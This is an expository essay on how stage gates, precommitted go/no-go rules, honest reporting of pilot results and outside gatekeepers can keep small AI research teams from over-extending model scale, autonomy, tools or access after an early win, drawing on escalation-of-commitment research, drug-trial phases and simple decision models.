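# Stage gates against capability escalation in small AI research teams after early wins

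## What stage gates, escalation of commitment and capability escalation are

A stage gate is a decision point between two stages of a project. Work stops there unless the project meets stated conditions. Manufacturers use stage gates to decide which new products to keep funding, and drug developers follow a similar sequence when they test a medicine in people. A small artificial intelligence (AI) team could use them too, particularly when it is tempted to move quickly to a more powerful system after a good first result.

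Suppose eight people have a new method for training AI models. They try it once, on a small model, which solves twice as many test problems as a model trained the usual way. Next month they could rent enough cloud computing power to train a model ten times larger. Or they could spend the month repeating the small experiment, checking the test for errors and finding out what else the model has learned to do. Nothing has gone wrong, and the larger run is more exciting. Whether it is the right choice depends on how much they can infer about a large model from one result on a small one, and on how much damage the large model could do if they have misread that result.

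The team over-extends if it goes further than its result warrants, however small the step. A large step is not over-extension if strong evidence supports it. Nobody appears to have studied systematically how often small AI teams over-extend. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on managers, the records of small drug companies and startups, clinical trials, stage-gated projects, and the conduct of AI developers, most of which have many more than eight people.

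### Four forms of capability escalation

Capability escalation is a move to a more powerful or less confined AI system. A team can make that move by training the model further, as in the example, or by using a bigger model, more data or more computing power. It can give the system more autonomy, for example by letting a model that used to wait for approval at every step work alone for hours. It can add tools, which are software the model operates itself, such as a web browser or a command line. It can also widen access from the eight colleagues to a hundred outside testers, and then to anyone who wants to download the model.

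Of these, only training reliably costs a lot of money. Connecting a model to a command line may take an afternoon and would not show up in a budget review. A team that thinks of escalation only as bigger training runs could therefore take the other steps without ever deciding to escalate. The forms also interact. Tests of a model in a chat window are weak evidence about the same model with a command line, because an error that wastes somebody's time in chat can delete files once the model is connected. Wider access, unlike a tool connection, can be impossible to undo, because the team cannot recall copies of a model that strangers have already downloaded.

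### The parts of a gate

A working gate has five parts: a stage of work, the evidence that stage must produce, a go/no-go rule, a gatekeeper and a consequence. For the eight-person team, the stage might be the month of repeat experiments, and the evidence might be five fresh runs plus a set of tests for dangerous behavior. The go/no-go rule is the condition that decides whether the project passes, and the team has to write it before anyone knows the result. For example, the rule could be that at least four of the five runs must show half the original gain. "We will see how the repeats look" doesn't qualify, because it doesn't specify which results would pass. The gatekeeper is the person or body that applies the rule, and the consequence is what then happens to the money, the computing time or the model.

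Writing the rule early is a form of precommitment, which means binding oneself to a future decision before the temptation to decide otherwise arises. Precommitments vary in strength. A team can easily ignore a note in a shared document, but a contract under which someone outside the team releases the computing budget is much harder to get around.

Robert Cooper, a Canadian professor of management, coined the term "stage gate" in product development, and it first appeared in print in 1988. According to Cooper (2026), in *Stage-Gate®*, the idea came from watching very successful project teams at leading companies and writing down what they did. Watching only successful teams cannot show that unsuccessful ones worked differently, but Cooper also drew on wider studies of why new products succeed. The standard version has five stages after the initial search for ideas: concept, business case,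 development, testing and launch. Before each stage there is a gate, where the senior managers who control the people and money it needs judge whether the project is ready and still worth doing. They can approve the project, kill it, put it on hold or "recycle" it, which means sending the work back for another attempt. Cooper compares this to stud poker, in which the bets grow as the players see more cards. NASA had held reviews between engineering phases since the 1960s, but Cooper points out that those reviews assessed only whether a project was ready, not whether it was still worth continuing.

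Drug testing follows the same logic with higher stakes. US regulations generally divide the study of a new drug in people into three phases, which eCFR's *§ 312.21 Phases of an investigation* defines by purpose and usual size. Phase 1 usually gives the drug to 20 to 80 people, to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 tests whether the drug works against a particular disease and looks for common short-term side effects, in no more than several hundred patients. Phase 3 weighs overall benefit against overall risk in several hundred to several thousand people. The number of people at risk therefore grows only as knowledge of the risk grows. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Step 3*, an undated guide for patients, reports that about 70% of drugs move on from Phase 1, about 33% of those move on from Phase 2, and 25–30% of the drugs in Phase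 3 move on from it.

### Escalation of commitment

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw published the founding experiment in research on why people fail to stop. He asked participants to imagine themselves responsible for an investment decision at a company whose income was falling. The company could put extra development money into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some participants chose the division themselves, and the rest read that somebody else had chosen it. All of them then saw five years of results. Half saw that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and half saw the reverse. Finally, participants divided a new sum between the two divisions as they liked.

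Staw found that people whose own choice had failed gave the failing division far more of the new money than people who had inherited the same failure. This is not rational, because who made the first decision does not affect where the next dollar will do the most good. The finding gave rise to the term escalation of commitment, which means continuing to invest in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. One common explanation is that people use the second decision to justify the first.

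The result has not held up well in every retest. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran the experiment in Polish with 365 people, about one and a half times Staw's sample, and found no effect of personal responsibility. Their participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. Unlike Staw, Białek and colleagues did not ask people to write a short justification of their first choice, which could matter if self-justification drives the effect. A preregistered retest, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, used the methods of experimental economics and found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial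 loss and when they had made the original investment. The effect seems to exist under some conditions, but nobody has yet established what they are.

### Persisting after bad news and expanding after good news

Staw's effect would not describe the eight-person team even if it were perfectly reliable. Escalation of commitment is a pattern of behavior in people who persist with a project after bad news, and this team has had good news. It has no failure to explain away and no losses to recover, so the usual explanations for escalation of commitment do not apply to it. Capability escalation is easy to confuse with escalation of commitment because the terms share a word, but it is a kind of step, which may be wise or foolish depending on the evidence.

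Half of Staw's participants received good news, as did half of those in the Polish retest, where people gave more to a division that had prospered. A sensible investor would do the same. The experiment could not distinguish a reasonable increase from an excessive one, which is the difference that matters after an early win.

In a separate line of research, the real-money experiments in *Gambling with the House Money and Trying to Break Even* supported a "house money effect", in which people take more risk after a gain, as gamblers do when they feel they are playing with the casino's money. This seems to contradict the idea that losses make people reckless, but Weber and Zuchel (2005), in *How Do Prior Outcomes Affect Risk Attitude?*, produced both patterns by changing how they presented the decision. People took more risk after losses than after gains when it was presented as managing a portfolio,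 and more after gains when it was presented as a two-stage betting game. A series of increasingly large training runs arguably resembles the betting game more closely, but no experiment has tested this with AI researchers.

Capability escalation can also lead to escalation of commitment. If the team trains the larger system because of its early win and the result disappoints, it has a costly project, a public promise and bad news, and research on escalation of commitment then applies directly. This is a reason to write the rule for the larger run before starting it, while the team has nothing to defend.

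### Futility rules and safety rules

Terms from clinical trials help describe what a gate's rule is meant to catch. *4.4 Futility, Efficacy, and Safety*, a teaching text on trial design, gives three reasons to end a trial early: the treatment is clearly working, the trial no longer has a realistic chance of reaching its goal, or the treatment is causing harm that outweighs its benefit. A futility rule stops a project because it is unlikely to work, while a safety rule stops it because of the harm it does or could do, even if it works. Trial statisticians can express both rules as numerical boundaries.

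A team that has just had a striking success will easily pass most futility rules. These rules are still useful because the success may be a fluke, and requiring the result to hold up in repeat runs would reveal that. But if the result is real, a futility rule can only lead to a decision to continue.

This gap is serious in AI because the ability that makes a project successful can also make it dangerous. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help its owners fix them and help attackers exploit them, and further training is likely to make it better at both. Strong test scores are then a reason to continue under a futility rule, but may be a reason to stop under a safety rule. A team that writes only a futility rule has no plan for the dangers of its method succeeding. Several large AI developers have tried to fill this gap with safety frameworks, which are published policies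 that require safeguards or a halt when a model has dangerous capabilities.

### What is particular to small teams

A team with one method usually cannot shelve it and carry on with other projects, as a large organization can. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, explain why this should affect decisions, using drug companies with only one or two drugs in development. If the managers of such a company stop the trials, they must either close the firm or start again on something else, and either way they may lose the value of skills they have built around that drug or company. They therefore have a private reason to continue with a drug whose prospects do not justify the cost. In a large firm, higher-level managers make the decision, and they choose among many drugs and gain nothing special from any one of them. Guedj and Scharfstein add that the same reasoning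 applies to managers who are simply too optimistic about their project. Excessive optimism seems the more likely problem for a team that has just had an early win.

When a team has only one project, nobody on the team is independent of it. A drug trial may have an external data monitoring committee, which CTTI's *Data Monitoring Committees* (2025) defines as an independent group outside the sponsoring organization that reviews the accumulating results for safety and benefit. The FDA can also delay or stop a study by imposing a clinical hold, for instance because the study exposes participants to unreasonable risk. In a team of eight, the people who ran the experiment will normally also write the go/no-go rule, interpret the evidence and decide whether they have passed. A go/no-go rule written by the people it will be used to judge is a self-set rule. Ungvarsky's *Escalation of commitment*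 (2021) repeats the standard advice to counter escalation of commitment by involving an outsider in the decision, whom a small team has to find for itself.

Money can make this worse. A shortage of cash acts as a crude gate, because a team that cannot afford the next step has to persuade an investor that it makes sense. Guedj and Scharfstein therefore predicted that small drug companies with large cash reserves would be most prone to press on. A young team can raise money most easily after an early win, so this outside check may disappear just when the team is most confident. Investors attracted by the win may also expect a quick follow-up.

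Development time used to act as another crude gate, and AI is shortening it. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World* (Cooper and Zhao, August 2026) says that firms using AI can now prototype, simulate and test in days instead of months. For a physical product, AI can generate a series of virtual prototypes and then help build a first version for customers to try. This is an account by experienced practitioners, not a measurement, and it concerns product companies in general. Still, the tools it describes do not require a large staff, and a small team working at this pace has far less time to reconsider between a good result and the next step.

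Cooper and Zhao want gatekeepers to ask "is there a good reason not to move ahead?" and, if there is none, to approve the project conditionally, with quick tests to follow. They argue that learning has become cheap and that managers are poor at picking winners. Their proposal runs against much of the original purpose of gates, and they acknowledge that it could create a "perpetual-go machine", in which an approved project continues from one short work cycle to the next even after its prospects have worsened. To prevent this, they propose a dashboard of live measures that would prompt a review when the signals turn bad, though they could find no existing product that does this for new-product development. The measures they list are commercial, such as the project's economic value and its likelihood of success. Moving ahead by default may well be sensible for a product whose failure would hurt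 only its maker, but it is much riskier for an AI system that could harm other people, because a project can score well on all of these measures without anyone measuring the harm it could do.

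## A decision model for going further after an early win

To judge whether a team has gone further than its evidence warrants, we need a model of how far the evidence warrants going. Guedj and Scharfstein built a simple one for drug companies deciding whether to move from Phase 1 to Phase 2. The algebra isn't specific to medicine, so it also applies to an eight-person AI team that has a good small-scale result and is considering a large training run.

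The model has four quantities. The chance that the next stage succeeds is p, the payoff from success is X, and the cost of the stage is I. The fourth, A, is what the team has left if it stops now, such as the price somebody would pay for the method as it stands. A failed stage pays nothing. A disinterested owner, who cares only about the value of the project, should go on if

pX − I ≥ A

Suppose X is 10, I is 5 and A is 0, in units of $100,000. The owner then needs p to be at least 50%, because a 50% chance of 10 is worth 5, which just covers the cost.

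The people running the project also get something out of continuing, whatever the result. Guedj and Scharfstein call this the private benefit, b, and a manager who counts it goes on if

pX − I + b ≥ A

With b at 1.5, the manager needs only a 35% chance of success to continue. Between 35% and 50%, the manager continues when the owner would have stopped.

### What the private benefit is for a founder

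For a drug company's managers, b is largely the value of skills they would lose with the project or the firm. A founder of an AI team may also value the salary, the job of running a company and the chance to work on a bigger model. Reputation can also add to b. In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a review of research on computing projects that continue after bad news, Desai and Chulkov (2009) explain that managers who stop a project they chose reveal that they made a mistake, so continuing can be rational for them even though it costs the firm money. A founder who has announced an early win to investors has a reputation to protect before any bad news arrives.

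Over-optimism has the same effect on the decision. If the true chance is 40% and the team believes it is 55%, the team expects to gain 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. A manager who knows the true chance and has a private benefit of 1.5 also expects to gain 0.5. An outsider could not distinguish the two cases by watching the decisions, but they need different remedies. Better evidence can correct over-optimism, but it won't change how much a founder enjoys running the company.

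A private benefit isn't always a fault. If the eight people own the whole company and spend only their own money, they may reasonably pay 1 for something they value at 1.5. Going on is a problem when they spend other people's money, when b is really over-optimism, or when someone outside the team could get hurt. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that scientists who found a firm and keep control of their idea have stronger incentives to make discoveries. Without private benefits, there might be fewer early wins.

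Investors are a weak check in the model because they can profit from funding a project that loses money on average. A team with cash C can raise the rest of the cost if pX − I > −C. When p is 40%, pX − I is −1, so any team with more than 1 in cash can raise the rest. A team with 2 needs 3 from new investors and can offer them a share of a payoff worth 4 on average. The new investors can expect a profit, and the expected loss falls on whoever supplied the first 2.

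### How much one win should change the estimate

The team can estimate the chance p from how often similar new methods scale, meaning they still work in a much larger model, and from the result of a pilot. Suppose 20% of these methods scale, and the pilot is a small trial that succeeds 80% of the time if the method scales and 30% if it doesn't. Out of 100 such methods, 20 scale, and 16 of those succeed in the pilot. Of the 80 that don't scale, 24 succeed anyway. Of the 40 methods that succeed, 16 scale, so one win raises the chance that the team's method scales from 20% to 40%.

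The win is real evidence, and it has doubled the chance of success to 40%. That is above the 35% the manager needs to go on, but below the 50% the owner needs. Before the pilot, both would have stopped. Now going on is worth 0.5 to the manager and −1 to the owner, so the manager would go on even though the owner should still stop.

*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies the same calculation to scientific papers. It gives the chance that a positive finding is true as (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α), where R is the prior odds that the idea is true, 1 − β is the chance that a study detects a true effect, and α is the chance of a false alarm. The team's numbers, R = 0.25, β = 0.2 and α = 0.3, again give 40%. The result depends heavily on α. If a method that doesn't scale could win a pilot only 5% of the time, the usual standard in science, one win would raise the chance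 to 80% and the owner would go on too.

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliably real pilots predict larger runs, using models trained on 25 different collections of data at 14 sizes, up to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would do better at 1 billion in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This is encouraging for teams choosing training data, but the figure is an average over all pairs, and close contests are presumably harder to call. The step in size was also only about sevenfold.

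Uneven tuning can also distort a pilot of a new training method. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are very sensitive to their hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as how fast the model learns. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried 4 settings at each size, they could see no regular relation between size and performance, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. A team that tunes its own method carefully and the standard method carelessly could therefore win a pilot for reasons that disappear in a larger model. Tuning both methods carefully takes fairly little compute, since the smallest of these models train in under an hour on a single graphics processor.

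### Five pilots, one announcement

Now suppose the team ran five independent pilots, perhaps with different versions of the method, and reports only that at least one of them won. A method that scales will almost certainly produce a win in five attempts, but a method that doesn't scale will also produce one 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵). The report therefore raises the chance that the method scales only from 20% to about 23%. If the team forgets the other four pilots, it will still put the chance at 40%. At 23%, even the manager with a private benefit of 1.5 would stop, so forgetting the other pilots is enough by itself to make the project continue.

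A team can overestimate an early win without anyone lying. One person may run several pilots and mention only the best one at a meeting, and the others then plan around it. In 2005, Ioannidis gave artificial intelligence methods as an example of a field in which analytical methods are still experimental and researchers report only the "best" results. The practice has continued. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, recount that Meta tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform before one release and then released the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulates this practice on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models. In the simulation, privately testing 20 variants and publishing the top one added about 50 points to a typical score of 1,200, enough for a weaker family of models to overtake a better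 one that had entered only once.

Reporting every pilot solves this problem. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) extends Ioannidis's formula to cases where several studies succeed. With the team's numbers, the extended formula gives these results for five pilots:

| Wins required | Methods that scale and pass | Methods that don't scale and pass | Chance that a passing method scales |
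|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | almost 100% | 83% | 23% |
| At least 2 | 99% | 47% | 34% |
| At least 3 | 94% | 16% | 59% |
| At least 4 | 74% | 3% | 86% |
| All 5 | 33% | 0.2% | 97% |

Requiring three wins in five pilots is enough for the disinterested owner. Requiring four gives much more confidence but rejects about a quarter of the methods that would have scaled, and requiring five rejects two-thirds of them. Knowing the exact number of wins is more informative than knowing only a minimum. If the team reports exactly one win in five, the chance that the method scales falls to about 0.4%, because a method that scales would rarely win so few.

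These figures assume that the team counts wins honestly. Ioannidis's model also covers bias, in which researchers make some failures look like successes, for example by switching to a more flattering measure. If the team does this with one failure in five, a single win raises the chance to only 32%.

They also assume that the pilots are independent, but versions of the same model rarely are. Yang and Chen calculated that choosing the best of 27 related variants can inflate a result about as much as choosing the best of 5 to 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar the variants are. Similarity therefore makes selective reporting less misleading, but it also weakens the evidence from repeated success. For example, if all five pilots share the same faulty test, five wins may be little more informative than one.

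### Going on in order to learn

So far the owner has had to choose between paying for the whole run and stopping, which is often the wrong choice. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin made this argument about a US plan to make liquid fuel from coal in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels*. They wanted the government to ask whether the idea was promising enough to justify one more round of research, given that it could still stop afterwards. Roberts and Weitzman (1981) set out the general theory in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*.

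Their reasoning can reverse the owner's decision at a 40% chance of success. Suppose the first fifth of the training run costs 1 and will reveal whether the chance of success is really 70% or 10%, with both equally likely. If it is 70%, the owner pays the remaining 4 for an average payoff of 7, and gains 3. If it is 10%, the owner stops. The average gain is 1.5, so the plan is worth 0.5 after subtracting the 1 already spent. Paying for the whole run in advance was worth −1, and the difference comes entirely from being able to stop. In the coal case, Weitzman and colleagues estimated that the government should keep funding the research even if it expected the fuel to cost up to $11 a barrel more than imported oil.

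Economists call such an opportunity a real option, after the financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. Desai and Chulkov warn that managers who ignore the value of this option will end projects too early. They also argue for trying risky ideas first when a firm will eventually keep only one, because the firm can still use the safe idea if the risky one fails, but if it settles for the safe idea, it never learns whether the risky one was better.

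This is a good argument for taking a next step, though often a smaller one than the team has in mind. In the example, a second pilot has a 50% chance of winning. If it wins, the chance that the method scales rises to 64% and the full run is worth 1.4. If it loses, the chance falls to 16% and the owner stops. The second pilot is therefore worth 0.7 before its own cost. If it costs 0.1, it is slightly better value than the first fifth of the large run, and it doesn't require building any of the larger model.

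The argument also depends on the team stopping when the results are bad. *What Is Not a Real Option* (Adner and Levinthal, 2004) argues that this is where firms go wrong. A financial option has an expiry date and a market price that nobody can improve by working harder. A research project usually has no fixed end date and no such outside measure of its value. A disappointing run shows only that the method failed with this data, this budget and this test. The team can always think of another version to try, so in the paper's account failure is impossible to prove. The paper recommends fixing the project's scope, deadline and criteria for abandonment in advance, but acknowledges that a rigid rule will sometimes end a project that was about to produce something valuable and unplanned. If the team would carry on regardless of the results, the staged run in the example is again worth −1.

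Some steps can't be staged. Weitzman and colleagues note that if a decision to proceed is irrevocable, the ordinary calculation applies and the extra value of staging disappears. A team can halt a training run halfway but can't undo a public release, so "we will learn from it" is a much weaker reason for releasing a model than for starting a training run.

### Harm to people outside the team

The owner and the manager disagree about b, but neither has counted anyone outside the project. Let h be the harm that outsiders suffer if the system works, for example because criminals use a model that finds software flaws. Counting that harm changes the condition for going on to

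p(X − h) − I ≥ A

Suppose further pilots have gone well, p has risen to 80%, and h is 5. The team gains 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 by continuing. Society as a whole gets 0.8 × 5 − 5 = −1. The difference of 4 is the expected harm, which the team doesn't bear.

More evidence that the method works will not close this gap. At 80%, going on is acceptable for society only if h is no more than 3.75, and even certainty of success would raise that limit only to 5. If h is larger than X, stronger evidence of success means a larger expected loss for society. With h at 12, raising p from 40% to 80% gives the team more reason to continue, since its loss of 1 becomes a gain of 3, but society's loss grows from 5.8 to 6.6.

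A pilot that measures whether the method works does not estimate h. Finding out whether h is 1 or 12 takes different tests with a different stopping condition, so better evidence of success cannot replace a safety rule. A safety rule may also be stricter than the inequality, because the inequality lets a large gain for the team outweigh serious harm to people who never agreed to the risk.

Outsiders can benefit too. Weitzman and colleagues argued for a public subsidy because a pioneering firm captures only part of the value of what it learns, while the rest of the industry learns from it as well. If the team's success would bring outsiders a net benefit of 5, continuing is worthwhile for society at any chance of success above 33%, which is lower than even the manager requires. A safety rule based on the assumption that every capable model is harmful would stop some projects that deserve to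 continue. The team has to find out whether its success would help or harm outsiders, and it can't judge that from its own enthusiasm.

### A rival who might go first

An AI team would probably find competition the most persuasive reason to hurry. If a rival takes the prize while the team is repeating its pilots, the team gets nothing.

This argument has some force in the model, but less than it seems to have. A rival makes waiting less valuable, but it doesn't make the full run profitable at 40%, where the run loses 1 on average. After two wins, at 64%, the run is worth 1.4 if the team starts now. Running a third pilot first would raise that to about 2.0, ignoring the pilot's cost, so the team should skip the pilot only if it sees more than about a 30% chance that a rival will take the whole prize in the meantime. A rival could also lower A, for instance if investors would abandon a team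 that paused. If stopping meant a loss of 1, the owner would be indifferent between stopping and starting the full run at 40%.

The argument is harder to answer when it concerns harm. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system, the team's own release may add little to the damage, making its h smaller than it first appears. But the rival can reason the same way about the team. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates a 2016 model by Armstrong and colleagues in which each firm's score in the race is its capability minus its safety effort. Cutting safety improves a firm's chance of winning and encourages its competitors to cut theirs. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes the same danger for two competing teams. Even if both understand the risks, each is tempted to take risks that society would consider irresponsible.

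*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the incentive to race into discounting, a hazard that falls partly on others, and a contest for the prize. Treating the contest separately is useful because winning mostly moves the prize from one team to another. A founder may include the whole prize in X, although much of it would exist whoever won.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. But unsafe choices also raised the player's risk of a setback on winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The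 researchers predicted that players would choose more safely with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but found no difference.

In later exploratory analyses of 338 participants, people were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. People who were behind also chose it more often than people who were ahead, though this result was weaker and depended on which other factors the analysis included. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test willingness to endanger strangers. If the pattern holds for AI teams, a team with an early win may feel less pressure to take safety risks than the teams trying to catch up with it, at least until one of those teams makes a risky move.

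## Experiments on how past success affects the decision to stop

Running more pilots helps a team only if it will lower its estimate when a pilot fails. Most experiments on past success test something like this willingness to adjust. Researchers give people a project that starts well, or a success on another project, and then see how quickly they stop when they get bad news.

### Staying longer after an earlier success

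*When Success Breeds Failure* (Bragger, Bragger and colleagues, 2003) came closest to testing the effect of an early win. Participants had repeated chances to put money into a failing venture, and some had taken part in a more profitable investment exercise six weeks earlier. Those participants invested more in the failing venture than the others did, and even more than people had put into the earlier, successful one. A review of this research, *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, 2026), reports 136 participants and describes the main result as a delayed exit, particularly when feedback was ambiguous.

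Ambiguous feedback, which participants could read as either good or bad, by itself also led them to invest more money and to invest more often. Hantula and Bragger (1999), in *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, had found a similar pattern. They first gave people either clear or ambiguous feedback, and then gave everyone bad news. Only the people who had received ambiguous feedback increased their spending, and the effect was smaller among those who had a standard for judging the feedback. Results in AI are often ambiguous in this way, for example when a new training method makes a model better at mathematics but worse at following instructions.

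In the 2003 experiment, participants who could buy information about their venture invested less than those who could not. People who bought information more often also withdrew sooner. The second finding is weaker evidence, because cautious people may both buy more information and withdraw earlier.

DeTienne, Shepherd and de Castro (2008) studied success within a single venture using a conjoint experiment, in which researchers vary several features of a described case and infer from people's choices how much each feature matters. According to Nickel and colleagues, 89 participants made 2,848 decisions about underperforming firms, or 32 each. People were more likely to persist with a firm when it had succeeded before, when they had personally invested more in it, and when they believed in the team's collective ability. An early win could plausibly strengthen that belief too.

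Persisting because of past success can be reasonable. A firm that has done well before may be more likely to recover, which would justify a higher p in the decision model. Even the participants who had completed the profitable exercise could have reasoned that ventures in this laboratory tend to make money. To show over-extension, an experiment must compare people's choices with a correct answer, and a preference for previously successful firms doesn't provide one.

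Past success could also make stopping easier. Nickel and colleagues cite work by Hayward and Shimizu (2006) in which strong performance gives managers a sense of security, which reduces the pressure to persist. A manager with other successes can more easily admit one failure. This is less likely to help a small team whose only success is the project it would have to stop.

### When a good first impression outlasts the evidence

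Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, designed an experiment with a correct answer. They also wanted to separate the effect of having made the first decision from the effect of having had a high opinion of the project. Earlier experiments had usually mixed the two. People who choose a project normally think well of it, so either could explain a later refusal to stop.

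The researchers described three ways a manager might come to continue with a failing product. In "decision involvement inertia", the manager understands the bad news but continues because they made the original decision, perhaps to avoid losing face. In "decision involvement distortion", the manager misreads the news because they made the original decision. In "belief inertia distortion", the manager misreads the news because they started with a high opinion of the product, even if they weren't involved in the decision.

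The 142 participants were business students, about a third of them working managers on an executive course. They read about a company considering whether to spend $2.5 million on machinery for a new truck valve. An analyst's report gave either a positive or a very positive forecast. The report also gave the weight of three uncertainties in the valve's financial success: market share (70%), the main competitor's response (22%) and market growth (8%).

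Participants in the high-involvement group decided whether to launch the valve. They learned that a success would probably speed their promotion to senior management, and each participant who chose to launch became the valve's brand manager. Participants in the low-involvement group gave their opinions anonymously to a boss who made the decision. In the story, they then spent two years on a different project. Both groups recorded what they expected to happen, so the researchers could compare their opinions before and after the bad news.

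Two years into the story, market share was well below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody could correct. Market growth was better than expected, and there was no news about the competitor. The analyst now expected the company to earn less by continuing than by selling the equipment immediately. In an earlier study using the same setting, all 20 academic experts who saw the financial information chose to stop. Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded 12 people who had not favored launching, and 68 of the remaining 130, or 52%, chose to continue.

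They then tested the three paths. If involvement made people continue despite understanding the news, involved people should have continued more often than uninvolved people with the same updated opinion of the valve, but the difference was not statistically significant. If involvement distorted how people interpreted the news, the two groups should have revised their opinions differently, but the researchers found no sign that they did.

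They did find signs that initial opinions distorted the revisions. Participants' new views of market share and market growth depended partly on how much they liked the project overall, when they should have depended only on their earlier view of that factor and the new figures. There was no such effect for the competitor's response, about which nobody had received any news. Participants also changed how much weight they gave each factor, although the new information did not concern this. When their rating of a factor improved, they tended to give it more weight, adding about two of the 100 points they had to distribute for each step up on a nine-point scale.

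Finally, people's initial enthusiasm affected their overall judgment twice, both directly and through these distorted details. Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that people have trouble recognizing when two pieces of information overlap.

Counting the same evidence twice could seriously mislead the team. After one win and one loss, the chance that its method scales is 16%. If the team counts the win a second time, perhaps because it also remembers how promising the method seemed afterward, it will put the chance at 34%. That is more than double the correct figure and just below the 35% at which the manager in the decision model continues.

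This explanation fits a team with an early win better than self-justification does, because the team has good reason to think highly of its method. An adviser who joins later and has heard only about the win may have the same problem, despite having made none of the earlier decisions. Biyalogorsky and colleagues therefore suggest giving the decision to somebody with no prior beliefs about the project, which is a stricter condition than not having started it.

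However, the evidence against an effect of involvement is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. With opinions held constant, involvement still multiplied the estimated odds of continuing by about 2.2, compared with 2.3 when the analysis ignored opinions. The uncertainty ranged from a slight reduction in the odds to a sixfold increase. The experiment shows more convincingly that people can persist without having made the first decision.

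The evidence for initial beliefs also has a gap, because randomly varying whether the first forecast was positive or very positive made no clear difference to how many people continued. The case for belief inertia rests mainly on statistical relationships between the opinions people reported, and the one for market share reaches the usual significance threshold only in a one-sided test. A forecast also differs from a success, since a team that has watched its own method work may hold its opinion more firmly, and with better reason, than someone who has read an analyst's report.

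Later work gives the belief explanation some support. In four experiments with 460 participants, Weeth and colleagues (2020, summarized by Nickel and colleagues) found that people's professional outlook affected escalation by changing how they updated their beliefs. People were more likely to persist when the project suited their outlook, for example when a research-oriented person judged an exploratory project. Most small AI teams consist of research-oriented people working on exploratory projects.

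### Prior success among the other causes of escalation

Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) combined more than 35 years of research on escalation of commitment in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies). They compared the proposed causes of escalation and the theories behind them. One of the most powerful causes was ego threat, where stopping would damage a person's reputation or self-image. A team that has announced an early win faces this threat when it considers stopping.

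According to *The psychology of project termination*, which draws on the meta-analysis, the three most studied causes of escalation are sunk costs (money already spent), self-justification, and how close a project is to completion. Nickel and colleagues list 16 earlier studies on decision history, emotion and motivation in escalation, of which only the two described above, from 2003 and 2008, tested the effect of prior success.

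The importance of ego threat seems to conflict with the truck-valve experiment, in which saving face explained little. Part of the disagreement may arise because most earlier studies did not control for what people believed at the start, as Biyalogorsky and colleagues point out. When they left beliefs out of their own analysis, involvement had a statistically significant effect, as it had in many of those studies. Combining such studies makes the estimate more precise but can't separate the effect of involvement from the effect of beliefs that nobody measured.

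Responsibility for a decision may also be only part of why people feel a project is their own. In two experiments with 208 participants, Lee and colleagues (2024, also summarized by Nickel and colleagues) found that escalation was highest when people had set the goal themselves, lower when someone had assigned it to them and lowest when they had inherited it. Responsibility did not explain the difference. This may matter more for a founding team, which sets almost all of its own goals, than for a department in a large company.

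### Taking risks after a gain

Research on gambling and investment instead examines whether people take more risk after winning money. Thaler and Johnson (1990) found in experiments that people often did, and named this the house money effect. *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* describes their suggested explanation, which is that people who have just won can think of a later loss as a smaller gain. If you win $100 and then lose $40, you can think of yourself as $60 ahead, which hurts less than simply losing $40. People are usually more cautious after a loss, but they will take a risk that offers a chance to win everything back, which Thaler and Johnson called the break-even effect.

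Studies of real bets give mixed evidence on whether winning leads people to take more risk. PsyPost's *How you bet after a win may depend on your personality* describes an analysis of bettors whose psychological traits researchers had measured years earlier. People who came out ahead on one day of betting wagered 45% more on average the next time they played, and they came back about 16% sooner. They may have bet more partly because they had more money. *Losses reduce subsequent risk taking among bettors* (2017) reports a study by researchers in Finland of more than 5,000 people betting at a horse race meeting. These bettors took less risk after losing, but they also tended to avoid losses when playing with money they had already won, the opposite of what the house money effect predicts.

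*How Do Humans Respond to Huge Financial Losses?* (2022) studies people who received £100,000 in cash and had to spread it across the possible answers to seven successive questions. They lost whatever they placed on a wrong answer, and most lost more than £90,000. People became more cautious after a loss. If winners take more risk than losers, the losers' added caution may therefore explain the difference, rather than any recklessness caused by winning.

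Weber and Zuchel found that how a choice is presented can also reverse the pattern, so winning may not make people bold in general.

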